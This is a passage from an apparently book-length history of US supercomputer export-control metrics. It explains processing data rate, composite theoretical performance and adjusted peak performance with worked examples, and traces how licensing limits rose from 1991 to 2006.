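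The minimax principle is deliberately the opposite of good practice in buying computers. If half of a program's operations run at 100 megaflops and half at 10, the slow half takes most of the time, and the whole program runs at about 18 megaflops, the harmonic mean. The National Academies' *The Current State of the Art in Evaluation of Supercomputers* recommended a weighted harmonic mean for anyone who had to combine such results, and advised against combining them at all without knowing the applications. The relevant figure under the minimax principle is closer to 100, because a determined buyer may have a program that avoids the slow operations.

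The principle had its largest effect on parallel machines. The committee would run the Toward Peak Performance test on the whole system. For every other test, it would measure one processor and multiply the result by the number of processors, whether or not they shared memory. Under this rule, the hypercube would score eight times as high as the two-processor machine. The committee knew that multiplying would overstate performance in everyday work and expected Toward Peak Performance to serve as a cross-check.

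Bailey and colleagues also considered earlier practice unfair to makers of machines with separate memories, because those machines received no discount while shared-memory machines received 25%. This is hard to reconcile with the rule Lawrence quoted, under which officials did not add separate processors together. The committee may have meant the cumulative total, which counted every processor in full.

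Two of the six members, whom the report does not name, objected to simple multiplication because in some fields the worst case is so rare, and so far from the average, that it is a poor guide. They preferred to run a copy of the test on every processor at the same time. On a hypercube, the two methods would give similar results because copies in separate memories do not interfere with one another. On a shared-memory machine, the copies would compete for memory, and the score would reflect the delay. Neither method measures how long processors wait for one another's results when they work on a single problem. The majority held that some real programs came close enough to perfect parallelism to justify multiplication, but the committee left the question open for later meetings. It excluded SIMD machines altogether.

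### Benchmark or formula

Benchmarks would have ended most of the disputes over PDR. A benchmark measures how fast a machine runs a program using whatever registers it has, so nobody needs to decide whether registers count as storage. Benchmarks also capture differences that a theoretical rate hides. According to the National Academies, scalar and vector speeds on a typical mid-1980s supercomputer could differ by a factor of 5 to 100, so a program's speed depended largely on its mix of the two.

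A benchmark score depends on software, especially on vector machines. At first, programs reached high speeds on these machines only after specialists had rewritten them by hand. Even in the mid-1980s, the result of a short test program could fall anywhere in a machine's speed range, depending on whether the compiler recognised that a loop could use vector instructions.

Hand tuning reduces this uncertainty, but only if the manufacturer makes an honest effort. To encourage that, the committee proposed having independent laboratories run the tests and publishing the results widely. Dongarra, one of the six members, already published a list of scores on the linear equations. A company that held back on the export test would look slow to every customer who read such a list. This would deter a maker of scientific computers, but would matter less to a company whose customers never looked at these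 scores.

Bailey and colleagues expected the first test, Toward Peak Performance, to correlate well with theoretical peak performance when properly tuned. If it does, officials could learn nearly as much by calculating the peak from a data sheet, without running the test. The case for benchmarks therefore rests mainly on the other three tests, which measure things that a peak rate leaves out.

A formula is easier to audit than a benchmark because an official can repeat the calculation at a desk, although the many readings of PDR show that this works only if the definitions are clear. To audit a benchmark, officials would need a machine in the right configuration. Manufacturers sell the same model with different numbers of processors and amounts of memory, and they seldom keep the largest version for testing. The committee's multiplication rule would have helped, because three of its four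 tests needed only one processor.

Benchmarks are hardest to apply to computers that have not been built. A company that is still designing a computer wants to know whether it will need a licence to sell it. If the rating comes from a formula, engineers can calculate it from the planned specifications. The National Academies noted that a simulation can replace a benchmark run when a system is not yet operational, but officials would then have to trust the manufacturer's simulation.

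### Why the Commerce Department kept a formula

It remains unclear why the department did not adopt the 1988 proposal. Lawrence, writing for the same office eight months after the committee's report, cited it for the idea that officials should assume the greatest possible overlap of work. She recommended revising the definitions or, failing that, publishing consistent interpretations with reasons. By 1991, according to Bell, the department wanted a new metric with a single value, which four tests with four limits would not have provided. The proposal was also far from ready to become a regulation, with no limits set, no method for SIMD machines and a split over multiprocessors.

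A later attempt is better documented. In May 2000 the department's technical advisory committee considered tying the control limits to Linpack, the family of linear-equation tests to which Toward Peak Performance belongs. GAO reported that the advisers called Linpack an accepted industry standard but objected that the score would vary with the operating system, and that an exporter might not know which one the customer would use. They suggested further study because the test might be more relevant to faster machines in future. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that designers could get around any benchmark the government chose. The second objection applies equally to a published formula.

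Some of the experts GAO consulted preferred a related scheme based on the Top 500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers by a public benchmark. The government could require a licence for any machine fast enough to enter the list, or to reach a chosen rank on it. The limit would then rise automatically as computers improved. Supporters also liked that anyone could test the measure. GAO did not assess whether the scheme was feasible, and the objection about operating systems would apply to it too.

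Benchmarks eventually entered the rules indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the alternatives suggested since 1999 had raised problems of definition or needed even more proprietary data than the existing formula. The bureau kept a calculation based on peak performance but used Linpack results and an analysis of real applications to set the weights at 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Exporters could then apply the formula without running benchmarks themselves.

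## Composite theoretical performance: the 1991 formula

### From COCOM's decision to American practice

COCOM adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP) in June 1990, during what Goodman and colleagues call a major reform effort. It also took many mass-market computer products off its list that month. President Bush had asked the allies in May to relax their controls dramatically.

Processing data rate no longer suited the machines that remained. Lawrence had shown that exporters could not apply it consistently to new designs, especially parallel computers. It also covered only part of the market, because American officials rated supercomputers in megaflops. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) put all computers on a single scale, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS is roughly comparable to one megaflop, but the formula also counts operations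 other than floating-point arithmetic and adjusts for word length.

The American government had meanwhile been trying to define a supercomputer. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a limit of 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. The industry thought this was too low. In January 1990 the department proposed three limits instead, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with different security conditions at each level depending mainly on the destination. Neither proposal became final.

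In November 1990 Bush refused to sign an export bill and ordered several changes on his own authority. In a memorandum (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), he gave the Secretary of State until 1 January 1991 to open negotiations on supercomputers, so that other supplier countries would not undermine the controls. He also promised that by 1 June the government would publish a method for adjusting licence conditions as the industry advanced. COCOM had already chosen a new metric five months earlier, and Bush did not ask for one. The talks between the United States and Japan from March to June 1991 gave the two governments an occasion to apply COCOM's metric to supercomputers.

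In its 2006 guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security dates the formula to 1990 in one passage and the start of its use to August 1991 in another. The two dates are consistent, since COCOM agreed on the metric about fourteen months before American officials began rating exports with it. The Commerce Department published a guide to the calculation in November 1991. The formula and the new definition of a supercomputer appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 6 February 1992.

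### The rate of one computing element

CTP is calculated from the rates of computing elements. The Export Administration Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2001) describes a computing element as the smallest unit that produces an arithmetic or logic result. An adder or a multiplier can be a computing element, and one chip may contain several. The exporter calculates a rate for each element, adjusts it for word length, and combines the results.

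The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 4* (2001) contains the full instructions. They are essentially the same as those in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), which revised the original text. The bureau warned that the revision might change the control status of some computers, so earlier ratings may differ in detail from later ones.

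The first step gives the effective calculating rate, R. With times in microseconds, the result is in millions of operations per second.

| What the element can do | Effective calculating rate (R) |
|---|---|
| Fixed-point arithmetic only | 1 ÷ (3 × addition time) |
| Floating-point arithmetic only | 1 ÷ addition time or 1 ÷ multiplication time, whichever is higher |
| Both | Both rates, calculated separately |
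| Simple logic, no arithmetic | 1 ÷ (3 × time for one exclusive OR) |
| Special logic, none of the operations above | Millions of results per second × word length ÷ 64 |

An exclusive OR, or XOR, compares two words bit by bit and marks the places where they differ. Because of the division by three, a fixed-point addition or an XOR counts a third as much as a floating-point operation that takes the same time. The regulations give no reason for choosing three.

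The formula omits instruction lengths, which contributed most of the bits in the PDR example. The timing rules also settle several of the disputes that Lawrence described. If the processor can work directly from its registers, the exporter uses the time for register operations. For a pipelined element, the exporter can assume a full pipeline and ignore the initial delay. An element that performs two identical operations per cycle gets double the rate, while one that performs an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counts as two elements. Exporters leave out unusually short times for special cases, such as multiplying by 0 or 1.

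### The adjustment for word length

The second step multiplies R by a factor, L, to give the theoretical performance (TP) of the element:

**TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96**

| Word length (bits) | L |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5/12 |
| 16 | 1/2 |
| 32 | 2/3 |
| 64 | 1 |
| 128 | 5/3 |

A 64-bit operation therefore counts as one theoretical operation. The word-length factor falls more slowly than the word length itself, so a 16-bit operation, with a quarter of the bits, counts as half. If a processor can use its 64-bit adder to perform four 16-bit additions at once, its rate rises fourfold while the factor halves, so its rating is double that for 64-bit additions.

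The exporter repeats the calculation for every word length that the element supports and keeps the highest result. Lawrence had recommended a similar approach for PDR. The adjustment does not apply to special logic processors because the formula for R already includes their word length.

The machine in the PDR example takes 0.1 microseconds for a 16-bit fixed-point addition, 0.2 for a 32-bit floating-point addition and 0.3 for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. Suppose one computing element performs all three operations.

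- Its fixed-point rate is 1 ÷ (3 × 0.1) = 3.33. Multiplied by 1/2, this gives 1.67 MTOPS.
- Its floating-point rate is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, because addition is faster than multiplication. Multiplied by 2/3, this gives 3.33 MTOPS.
- The higher figure is the rating, so the machine has a CTP of 3.33 MTOPS.

The same changes to this machine have very different effects under the two metrics:

| Change to the original machine | PDR (Mbit/s) | CTP (MTOPS) |
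|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 3.33 |
| Instructions of 48 bits instead of 32 | 489 | 3.33 |
| Fixed-point addition time halved | 550 | 3.33 |
| 64-bit floating-point operands instead of 32-bit, at the same speed | 397 | 5.00 |
| Both floating-point times halved | 419 | 6.67 |
| Either floating-point operation in 0.01 microseconds | 499 | 66.7 |

The last machine does floating-point additions twenty times as fast as the original. Its CTP is also twenty times as high, but its PDR is only 40% higher. For anyone worried about weapons simulations, this is a large improvement.

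Because the formula takes the highest result, the rating can stay the same when a computer gets faster. For example, halving the fixed-point addition time raises the fixed-point figure from 1.67 to 3.33 MTOPS, which only equals the floating-point figure. The rating doesn't change, even though programs that mostly count and sort would run much faster.

The rating also depends on how the maker divides up the hardware. If the original machine had a separate floating-point coprocessor and both units could run at once, they would count as two elements. The combined rating would be 3.33 + 0.75 × 1.67, or 4.58 MTOPS.

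### Combining the elements

The third step ranks the elements from fastest to slowest. The first counts in full, and a coefficient, C, reduces each of the others:

**CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**

For elements that share a memory, C is normally 0.75, as in the PDR rules. The hypothetical Delta 4, for example, has four processors that share a memory. Each runs at 50 million cycles per second and finishes two 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. If the two results are an addition and a multiplication, the machine has eight elements of 50 MTOPS each.

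- The first element contributes 50 MTOPS.
- The other seven contribute 7 × 0.75 × 50 = 262.5 MTOPS.
- The Delta 4 therefore has a CTP of 312.5 MTOPS, before counting its fixed-point units.

If each processor performed two additions per cycle instead, the machine would have four elements of 100 MTOPS and a CTP of 325. In either case, if each processor also had a 32-bit fixed-point adder that worked at the same time and finished one result per cycle, each processor's performance would rise by another 33 MTOPS.

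For elements with separate memories, the coefficients also depend on the number of elements and the speed of the connections:

| Position in the ranking | Shared memory | Separate memories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.75 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.75 | 0.45 × k |
| Above 256 | 0.75 | 0.30 × k |

To find k, the exporter adds up the maximum data rates of all the channels connected to an element, in megabytes per second, and divides by 20. The value cannot exceed 1, so a total above 20 megabytes per second does not raise it further.

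Suppose a machine without shared memory has 1,024 elements of 20 MTOPS each, with connections fast enough for k to equal 1. The elements add up to 20,480 MTOPS, but the machine's CTP is only 7,205. With shared memory, its CTP would be 15,365. The coefficients presumably fall because it is hard to keep so many separate processors busy on one problem.

Some machines combine the two designs, with processors sharing memory only within their group. The exporter first rates each group, then combines the ratings using the rule for separate memories.

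The formula improves on PDR most clearly for Lawrence's two machines, the shared-memory machine with two processors and the hypercube with sixteen, which PDR had ranked in the wrong order. If each processor is a single element of 10 MTOPS, the two-processor machine has a CTP of 17.5. The hypercube has a CTP of 122.5 with fast connections, and 32.5 if each processor's channels carry only 4 megabytes per second. The hypercube would rate below the two-processor machine only if those channels carried less than about 1.3 megabytes per second.

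CTP also made it possible to rate SIMD machines, in which one control unit directs many processing elements, because it counts any element that produces a result. A machine with 1,000 elements of 1 MTOPS each and fast connections between them would rate about 353 MTOPS.

### Sudden jumps and excluded networks

Under two exceptions, a small difference in design could change the rating several times over. The first let exporters divide the 0.75 coefficient for shared memory by the number of elements if only one element could use the memory channel at a time. It applied only if each element rated no more than 30 MTOPS and the machine rated no more than 194 MTOPS under the normal calculation.

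Eight 30-MTOPS elements on a single channel would rate 187.5 under the normal rule, so the exporter can use the reduced coefficient, which gives about 50. A ninth element raises the normal result to 210, and the exception no longer applies. The rating therefore rises from about 50 to 210, although the ninth element may add little real speed when all nine are waiting for the same channel.

Under the second exception, slow connections do not lower the coefficients of powerful processors. If elements 2 to 12 rate more than 50 MTOPS each, their coefficient is 0.75 regardless of k. With separate memories and connections of 2 megabytes per second, twelve elements of exactly 50 MTOPS have a combined rating of 91 MTOPS, while twelve elements of 51 MTOPS have a combined rating of 472 MTOPS.

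The formula does not combine the performance of computers joined by a local area network, by shared input and output devices, or by a connection that depends on software. Four Delta processors sold as separate computers on an office network would rate 87.5 MTOPS each, again without their fixed-point units. CTP corrected how parallel machines were rated only where the maker had built special hardware to connect the processors.

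### Machines that do no arithmetic

PDR rated any machine without addition or multiplication instructions at zero. Under CTP, a processor that performs only XORs on 64-bit words, at 200 million per second, rates 66.7 MTOPS, because the formula divides its rate by three. A special logic processor that produces 200 million 64-bit results per second by more complex operations rates the full 200 MTOPS.

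CTP converts logic and arithmetic into a common unit, so codebreaking equipment appeared on the same scale as scientific computers. The 1988 benchmark committee had wanted a separate test and limit for logical operations. A single scale is simpler to administer but requires fixed conversion rates between logic and arithmetic. Exporters use the logic formulas only for elements that do no arithmetic, so logical operations add nothing to the rating of an element that can do both.

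### Gordon Bell's objections

Bell, then chief scientist of the computer maker Stardent, criticized the new metric on 28 May 1991, shortly before the United States and Japan finished their talks. He believed the Bureau of Export Administration had treated Bush's request for negotiations as permission to invent a new definition of a supercomputer. COCOM had in fact adopted CTP before Bush made the request, but most of Bell's criticisms concerned the formula itself.

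His main complaint was that no computer could ever achieve its CTP. The metric combines floating-point, fixed-point and logical operations with word lengths, data rates and constants that he considered random. He wrote that it measured "thing" operations, which have no physical meaning. A computer's rating would be randomly too high or too low compared with its speed on any real program.

The Delta 4 supports Bell's objection. A program that kept all the machine's adders and multipliers busy would produce 400 million 64-bit results per second, well above its rating of 312.5 MTOPS, while a program that had to wait for data might produce 100 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described CTP as a value that a computer would not exceed, but because of the 25% discount, this is not strictly true of a machine with several elements. CTP can still be useful for ranking computers if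 its errors are similar from one machine to the next, but Bell's objection is serious because the errors need not be similar.

He also pointed out that a computer performing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could have the same rating as one performing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 1994 text, a simple logic processor reaches 50 MTOPS with 300 million 16-bit operations per second, and a floating-point processor reaches it with 50 million 64-bit operations per second. A single limit applies equally to both, even though neither would be useful for the other's work.

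Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the controls. An official worried about codebreaking may think a very fast 16-bit logic machine should require a licence. But Bell thought the equivalence would bring more companies under the rules regardless of what their machines could do. He expected their engineers to lose time calculating ratings that civil servants would then check every year.

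Bell thought PDR was acceptable for anyone who insisted on a single number. He thought it indicated how well a machine could do 64-bit arithmetic, came close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised, and could be checked by experiment. The last claim is partly convincing, because the PDR formula describes a mixture of instructions that an engineer could write as a program and time. The first two are hard to accept, because PDR depended so little on floating-point speed. Bell's description fits megaflops much better, the measure officials had actually been using for supercomputers.

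He proposed instead to set limits with benchmarks chosen for the military use that officials feared. He also suggested that the government state its objectives and ask suppliers to propose a metric that changed over time. Unlike a fixed formula, this approach could test computers on the uses that worried officials and adjust the threshold as the industry advanced. It would also have given manufacturers, who had an interest in loose controls, a large part in designing them.

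### The officials' criteria

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 1991 guide already recognised the four criteria for a rating system: it should be easy to use, independent of software and open to audit, and it should produce a single number.

Results on Bell's benchmarks depend on software. Using two benchmarks would also give officials two numbers, so they would need a rule for machines that exceeded one limit but not the other. Bell wanted a figure that someone could audit by running the machine, while the officials were satisfied with one that could be audited by repeating the calculation.

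CTP does less well on ease of use. Before combining the elements, an exporter has to find out which can operate at the same time. Under the regulations, the exporter constructs a sequence of instructions that starts the slowest unit first and the fastest last, then checks which units are busy in each cycle. The combination with the highest CTP determines the rating. Finding this combination can require detailed knowledge of the processor, although the final calculation is only multiplication and addition.

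Under the rules, a computer was assumed to perform operations in parallel if the manufacturer claimed that it did in a manual or brochure. A company that exaggerated in its sales literature could therefore give its product a higher export rating than its actual performance justified.

### The limit of 195 MTOPS

On 7 June 1991 the White House announced the result of the talks with Japan. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined supercomputers as computers above 195 MTOPS. The American regulations also included machines at exactly 195, so the exception for a shared memory channel stopped at 194.

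The limit for ordinary licensing was much lower, at 12.5 MTOPS before September 1993, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. The machine in the PDR example, at 3.33 MTOPS, was below this. The Delta 4 was a supercomputer and would have remained one with three processors, which rate 237.5 MTOPS without their fixed-point units. With two, it would have rated 162.5 MTOPS, below the supercomputer threshold.

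The new limit was higher than some that the Commerce Department had proposed earlier, and Goodman and colleagues report that it freed some machines, including the Cray XMS, from supercomputer controls. But it was not high by the standards of older supercomputers such as the Cray-1, which dated from the mid-1970s. If the Cray-1's 160 megaflops came equally from an adder and a multiplier, these two units alone would give it 80 + 0.75 × 80 = 140 MTOPS, and its other arithmetic and logic units would add to that.

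Bell had warned that powerful workstations and microprocessors were close to the performance range that concerned the bureau, 200 to 1,500 MTOPS. He was soon proved right, as workstation makers began to be classified as supercomputer companies and face stricter security conditions. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee urged him to raise the limit because the company's machines now exceeded it.

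These machines crossed the limit mainly because it stayed fixed while processors improved. A fixed limit in megaflops would have caused the same problem. Bush had promised in his memorandum a way to adjust licence conditions to such advances, but the definition announced in June 1991 set a fixed limit of 195 MTOPS, which remained in place until February 1994.

Bell also expected foreign buyers to get around the limit by buying several smaller computers. A customer who could not import a supercomputer of several thousand megaflops could assemble one from machines of 50 to 100 megaflops, each below the limit. The rules would apply to the machines' combined CTP if the manufacturer supplied special hardware to connect them as part of the system, but each machine would be rated separately if the customer joined them with an ordinary network.

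## Rising limits and the change to adjusted peak performance in 2006

The supercomputer limit of 195 MTOPS lasted less than three years. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration raised it to 1,500, and by 2002 exporters could send machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS to most buyers in China without applying for a licence. These increases did not change the CTP formula. The government replaced it in 2006 because raising the limit could not correct the order in which it ranked machines.

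### What each limit applied to

Before 1994, the threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS, which was also the limit for shipping to many countries under a general licence, a standing permission that needs no application. The 1994 rule raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS and the general licence limit to 1,000, or 500 for countries on a nuclear proliferation list. To match a change in COCOM's list, the bureau also let exporters ship machines of up to 260 MTOPS to most of the world without applying.

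The United States had wanted to define supercomputers as machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan, its partner in the supercomputer agreement, would not accept a threshold above 1,500 MTOPS.

Two years later the definition disappeared. With the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the Clinton administration removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules and sorted every country into one of four tiers:

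- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters could ship computers of any speed.
- Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and much of Latin America. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East. Exporters needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.
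- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, to which the United States allowed almost no exports.

These ceilings were separate from the performance level, agreed between the United States and its allies, at which a computer entered the control list for national security reasons. If a machine was above the list level but below the ceiling for its destination, the exporter could ship it under a licence exception (called a general licence before March 1996), subject to certain conditions. For example, the buyer could not use the machine in a weapons programme or resell it without permission.

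The table shows the two kinds of limit in MTOPS.

| Date | Control list level | Tier 2 ceiling | Tier 3 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 260 | 10,000 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| October 2000 | 6,500 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 6,500 | none | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 28,000 | none | 190,000 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | none | 190,000 |

The limits also rose in smaller steps in between. The list level rose to 2,000 in 1998. Just before the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the ceilings were 33,000 for Tier 2 and 20,000 for Tier 3. Tier 2 had no ceiling from 2001 because President Clinton merged it with Tier 1.

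McLoughlin and Fergusson date the Tier 3 ceiling of 190,000 to 5 March 2002. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) that took effect the same day raised the list level to 28,000 but kept 85,000 in several related provisions, including the one on reporting shipments to Tier 3. In December 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) raised the list level to 190,000, the same as the ceiling. Exporters could then ship machines up to that level to any country not under embargo or sanctions without using an exception.

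In a defence law for 1998, Congress had also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Any of four departments could then force a licence application by objecting within ten days. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months, so it lagged behind the ceilings. When the Tier 3 ceiling rose to 28,000 in October 2000, the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

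The limit for countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism hardly changed. In 1994 exporters needed a licence to sell Iran or Syria any computer rated at 6 MTOPS or more, about the rating of an Intel 386, a processor from the mid-1980s. The limit was still 6 MTOPS in early 2006.

### The case for higher limits

The government justified raising the limits mainly by what buyers could already get elsewhere. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, because manufacturers were putting several fast microprocessors into one workstation and the software for dividing a problem among them was improving. It believed that machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. The ceilings became 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 MTOPS for all buyers in Tier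 2.

The limit of 28,000 MTOPS came from a similar forecast. According to GAO, the fastest mass-market microprocessor in August 2000 was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 by autumn. The government also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, so it set the limit slightly above that.

Tier 3 had separate limits for civilian and military buyers because the agencies had judged eight-processor machines harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. By 2000 the agencies no longer believed this, and the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the distinction.

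Intel's new Itanium server processor reportedly prompted the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. One Itanium rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them rated 190,000.

| Date | Tier 3 ceiling (MTOPS) | Processor or computer of the time (MTOPS) | Ceiling as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market microprocessor, 3,000–4,000 | 7–9 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Itanium, 6,500 | 29 |
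| 2004 | 190,000 | New desktop computers, 6,000–12,000 | 16–32 |

The ceiling therefore rose faster than processor speed between 2000 and 2002. The government was allowing for servers with more processors as well as faster processors.

GAO objected that a computer's availability does not indicate how much harm it can do. The 1998 law required the president to describe every military use of computers at the proposed level and to assess the effect on American security. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had found 172 military applications run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. GAO could identify only 22 applications in the president's August 2000 report, and no assessment of their effect on security.

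The president's reports argued that military projects need more than hardware, that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries had little experience with such projects, and that the United States needed to keep its lead in making processors and computers. But the reports acknowledged that Russia and China, the two countries that worried officials most, had the expertise for some of these projects.

Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, an often-repeated example that McLoughlin and Fergusson include. That rating was almost five times the supercomputer limit in 1993. From January 1996 even a military buyer in Tier 3 could import such a machine without a licence, although it was still just as useful for designing aircraft. GAO was right that the government had not considered this, but a stricter limit would have achieved little once ordinary microprocessors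 were several times faster than the Cray.

### Why CTP ranked machines wrongly

In December 1997, officials, computer companies and academics met under the auspices of the Defense Department to review the CTP metric. They still considered it adequate for a single computing element, but found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They also recommended reviewing any metric every two years.

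By 2000 opinion had turned against composite theoretical performance (CTP), which was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO said that MTOPS depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on a processor's clock rate, and ignored how quickly data could reach the processor from memory. The first point is exaggerated, because CTP also depends on how many operations a processor completes per cycle and on their word length. The second is correct, and it matters a great deal when comparing vector supercomputers with machines built from ordinary scalar microprocessors. CTP gave both full credit for their arithmetic units, even though the scalar machines spend more of their time waiting for data.

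The error grew in the late 1990s, when makers of ordinary microprocessors added multimedia units, which speed up sound and video by performing several operations on short words at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) found that counting these operations could overstate a machine's ability to do scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

For example, a hypothetical processor runs at 1,000 million cycles per second and finishes one 64-bit floating-point result per cycle, so it rates 1,000 MTOPS. The maker then adds a multimedia unit that can work at the same time and finishes two 32-bit floating-point results per cycle.

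- The new unit rates 2,000 × 2/3 = 1,333 MTOPS. This is the higher rating, so it counts in full.
- The old unit now counts at 75%, or 750 MTOPS.
- The processor's CTP rises from 1,000 to 2,083 MTOPS.

The rating has doubled, but a simulation that needs 64-bit numbers runs no faster. Units like this also made the rating harder to calculate without the manufacturer's unpublished design details.

Critics disagreed about what should replace the metric. GAO described a proposal to count processors, which would have been simple and would not have required a new limit each time chips got faster. Commerce's technical advisers objected that it was no more accurate than MTOPS and that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They also rejected a measure based on power consumption, because two equally fast machines could score differently if one had a larger case. A Defense Department official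 suggested measuring the rate at which data moved between processor and memory. This would have directly addressed the weakness GAO had identified, but such formulas needed even more unpublished data than CTP.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single parameter could adequately measure a system's performance and that the controls should end. President Clinton also came to favour ending them in his last weeks in office, but the 1998 law required him to keep them. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report a more cautious view that an imperfect scale everyone understood was better than none.

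### The formula for adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the government's needs and the results of benchmark tests. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new metric, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously that December. It came into force in the United States on 24 April 2006. A committee of industry and government representatives had developed the formula.

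The exporter calculates it in four steps:

1. For each processor, count the floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that it can finish in one clock cycle.
2. Divide this count by the length of a cycle to get the processor's rate, R.
3. Multiply the rate by a weight, W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.
4. Add up the results for all the processors in the machine.

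**APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ**

Adjusted peak performance is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. Each core, a complete processor on a chip, counts separately. The exporter no longer has to rank the elements, adjust for word length or apply the 25% discount for additional processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security works through many real machines in its 2006 guide. The two below are a vector processor from the Cray X1E supercomputer and one core of AMD's Opteron, an ordinary server chip. A gigahertz is a billion cycles per second, and a picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

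| | Cray X1E processor | Opteron core |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.13 gigahertz | 2.6 gigahertz |
| Length of a cycle | 885 picoseconds | 385 picoseconds |
| 64-bit results per cycle | 16 | 2 |
| Rate (R) | 0.0181 teraflops | 0.0052 teraflops |
| Weight (W) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| APP | 0.0163 WT | 0.00156 WT |

The Cray processor has eight vector pipelines, each completing an addition and a multiplication per cycle. Each cycle, the Opteron completes one instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which counts as two operations.

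The Cray processor has the peak speed of about three and a half Opteron cores, but its APP equals that of more than ten. Under CTP, a small server with two dual-core Opteron chips sharing memory would have rated 16,250 MTOPS, counting only 64-bit arithmetic. The Cray processor would have rated lower on the same basis, between 13,800 and 15,800 MTOPS, depending on how the exporter divided its pipelines into elements. Under APP, the server rates 0.00624 WT, less than half of the Cray processor's 0.0163 WT.

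### What the weights assume

APP's weights assume that vector processors reach three times as large a fraction of their peak speed as all other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security based both weights on benchmarks and real programs, but it called the 0.3 weight for non-vector processors a rough approximation and acknowledged that the efficiency of large computers varied widely. Like CTP, APP does not measure memory speed, so a scalar machine with unusually fast memory still gets a weight of 0.3.

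A processor's rating therefore depends heavily on whether it counts as a vector processor. To qualify, it must have instructions that perform calculations on whole columns of 64-bit numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that hold 64 numbers each. The multimedia units of 2006 did not meet this definition, so chips containing them got the lower weight. The Cray X1E has 128 vector registers that hold exactly 64 numbers each. If they held 63, its rating would fall by two thirds, to 0.0054 WT, with hardly any loss of speed.

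Some processors can do both vector and scalar arithmetic. The exporter adds the two contributions if a program can use both at once, and otherwise takes the higher one. The guide leaves out the scalar units of NEC's SX-8 supercomputer because using all the units at full speed together is nearly impossible.

Sales literature may not be enough to rate a computer built from reconfigurable chips, whose circuits the user can rearrange after purchase, because such a chip has no fixed number of results per cycle. For one such machine, the SRC-7, the guide uses 50 operations per cycle for each chip, a figure that had to be found by experiment.

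### Machines that rate zero

A processor that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is, because there are no operations to count in the first step. The example machine from the chapters on the older metrics had a PDR of 357 Mbit/s and a CTP of 3.33 MTOPS, but its APP is zero because its floating-point numbers are only 32 bits long. The processor that performs 200 million logical operations per second on 64-bit words had a CTP of 66.7 MTOPS, but its APP is also zero.

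The government deliberately based APP on 64-bit floating-point speed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded was the best way to separate vector supercomputers from mass-market machines. Leaving out shorter word lengths kept multimedia units from inflating the ratings. The change also addressed Gordon Bell's objection that CTP gave the same rating to machines with entirely different uses. But APP ignores integer and logical operations completely, a serious drawback for anyone concerned about codebreaking.

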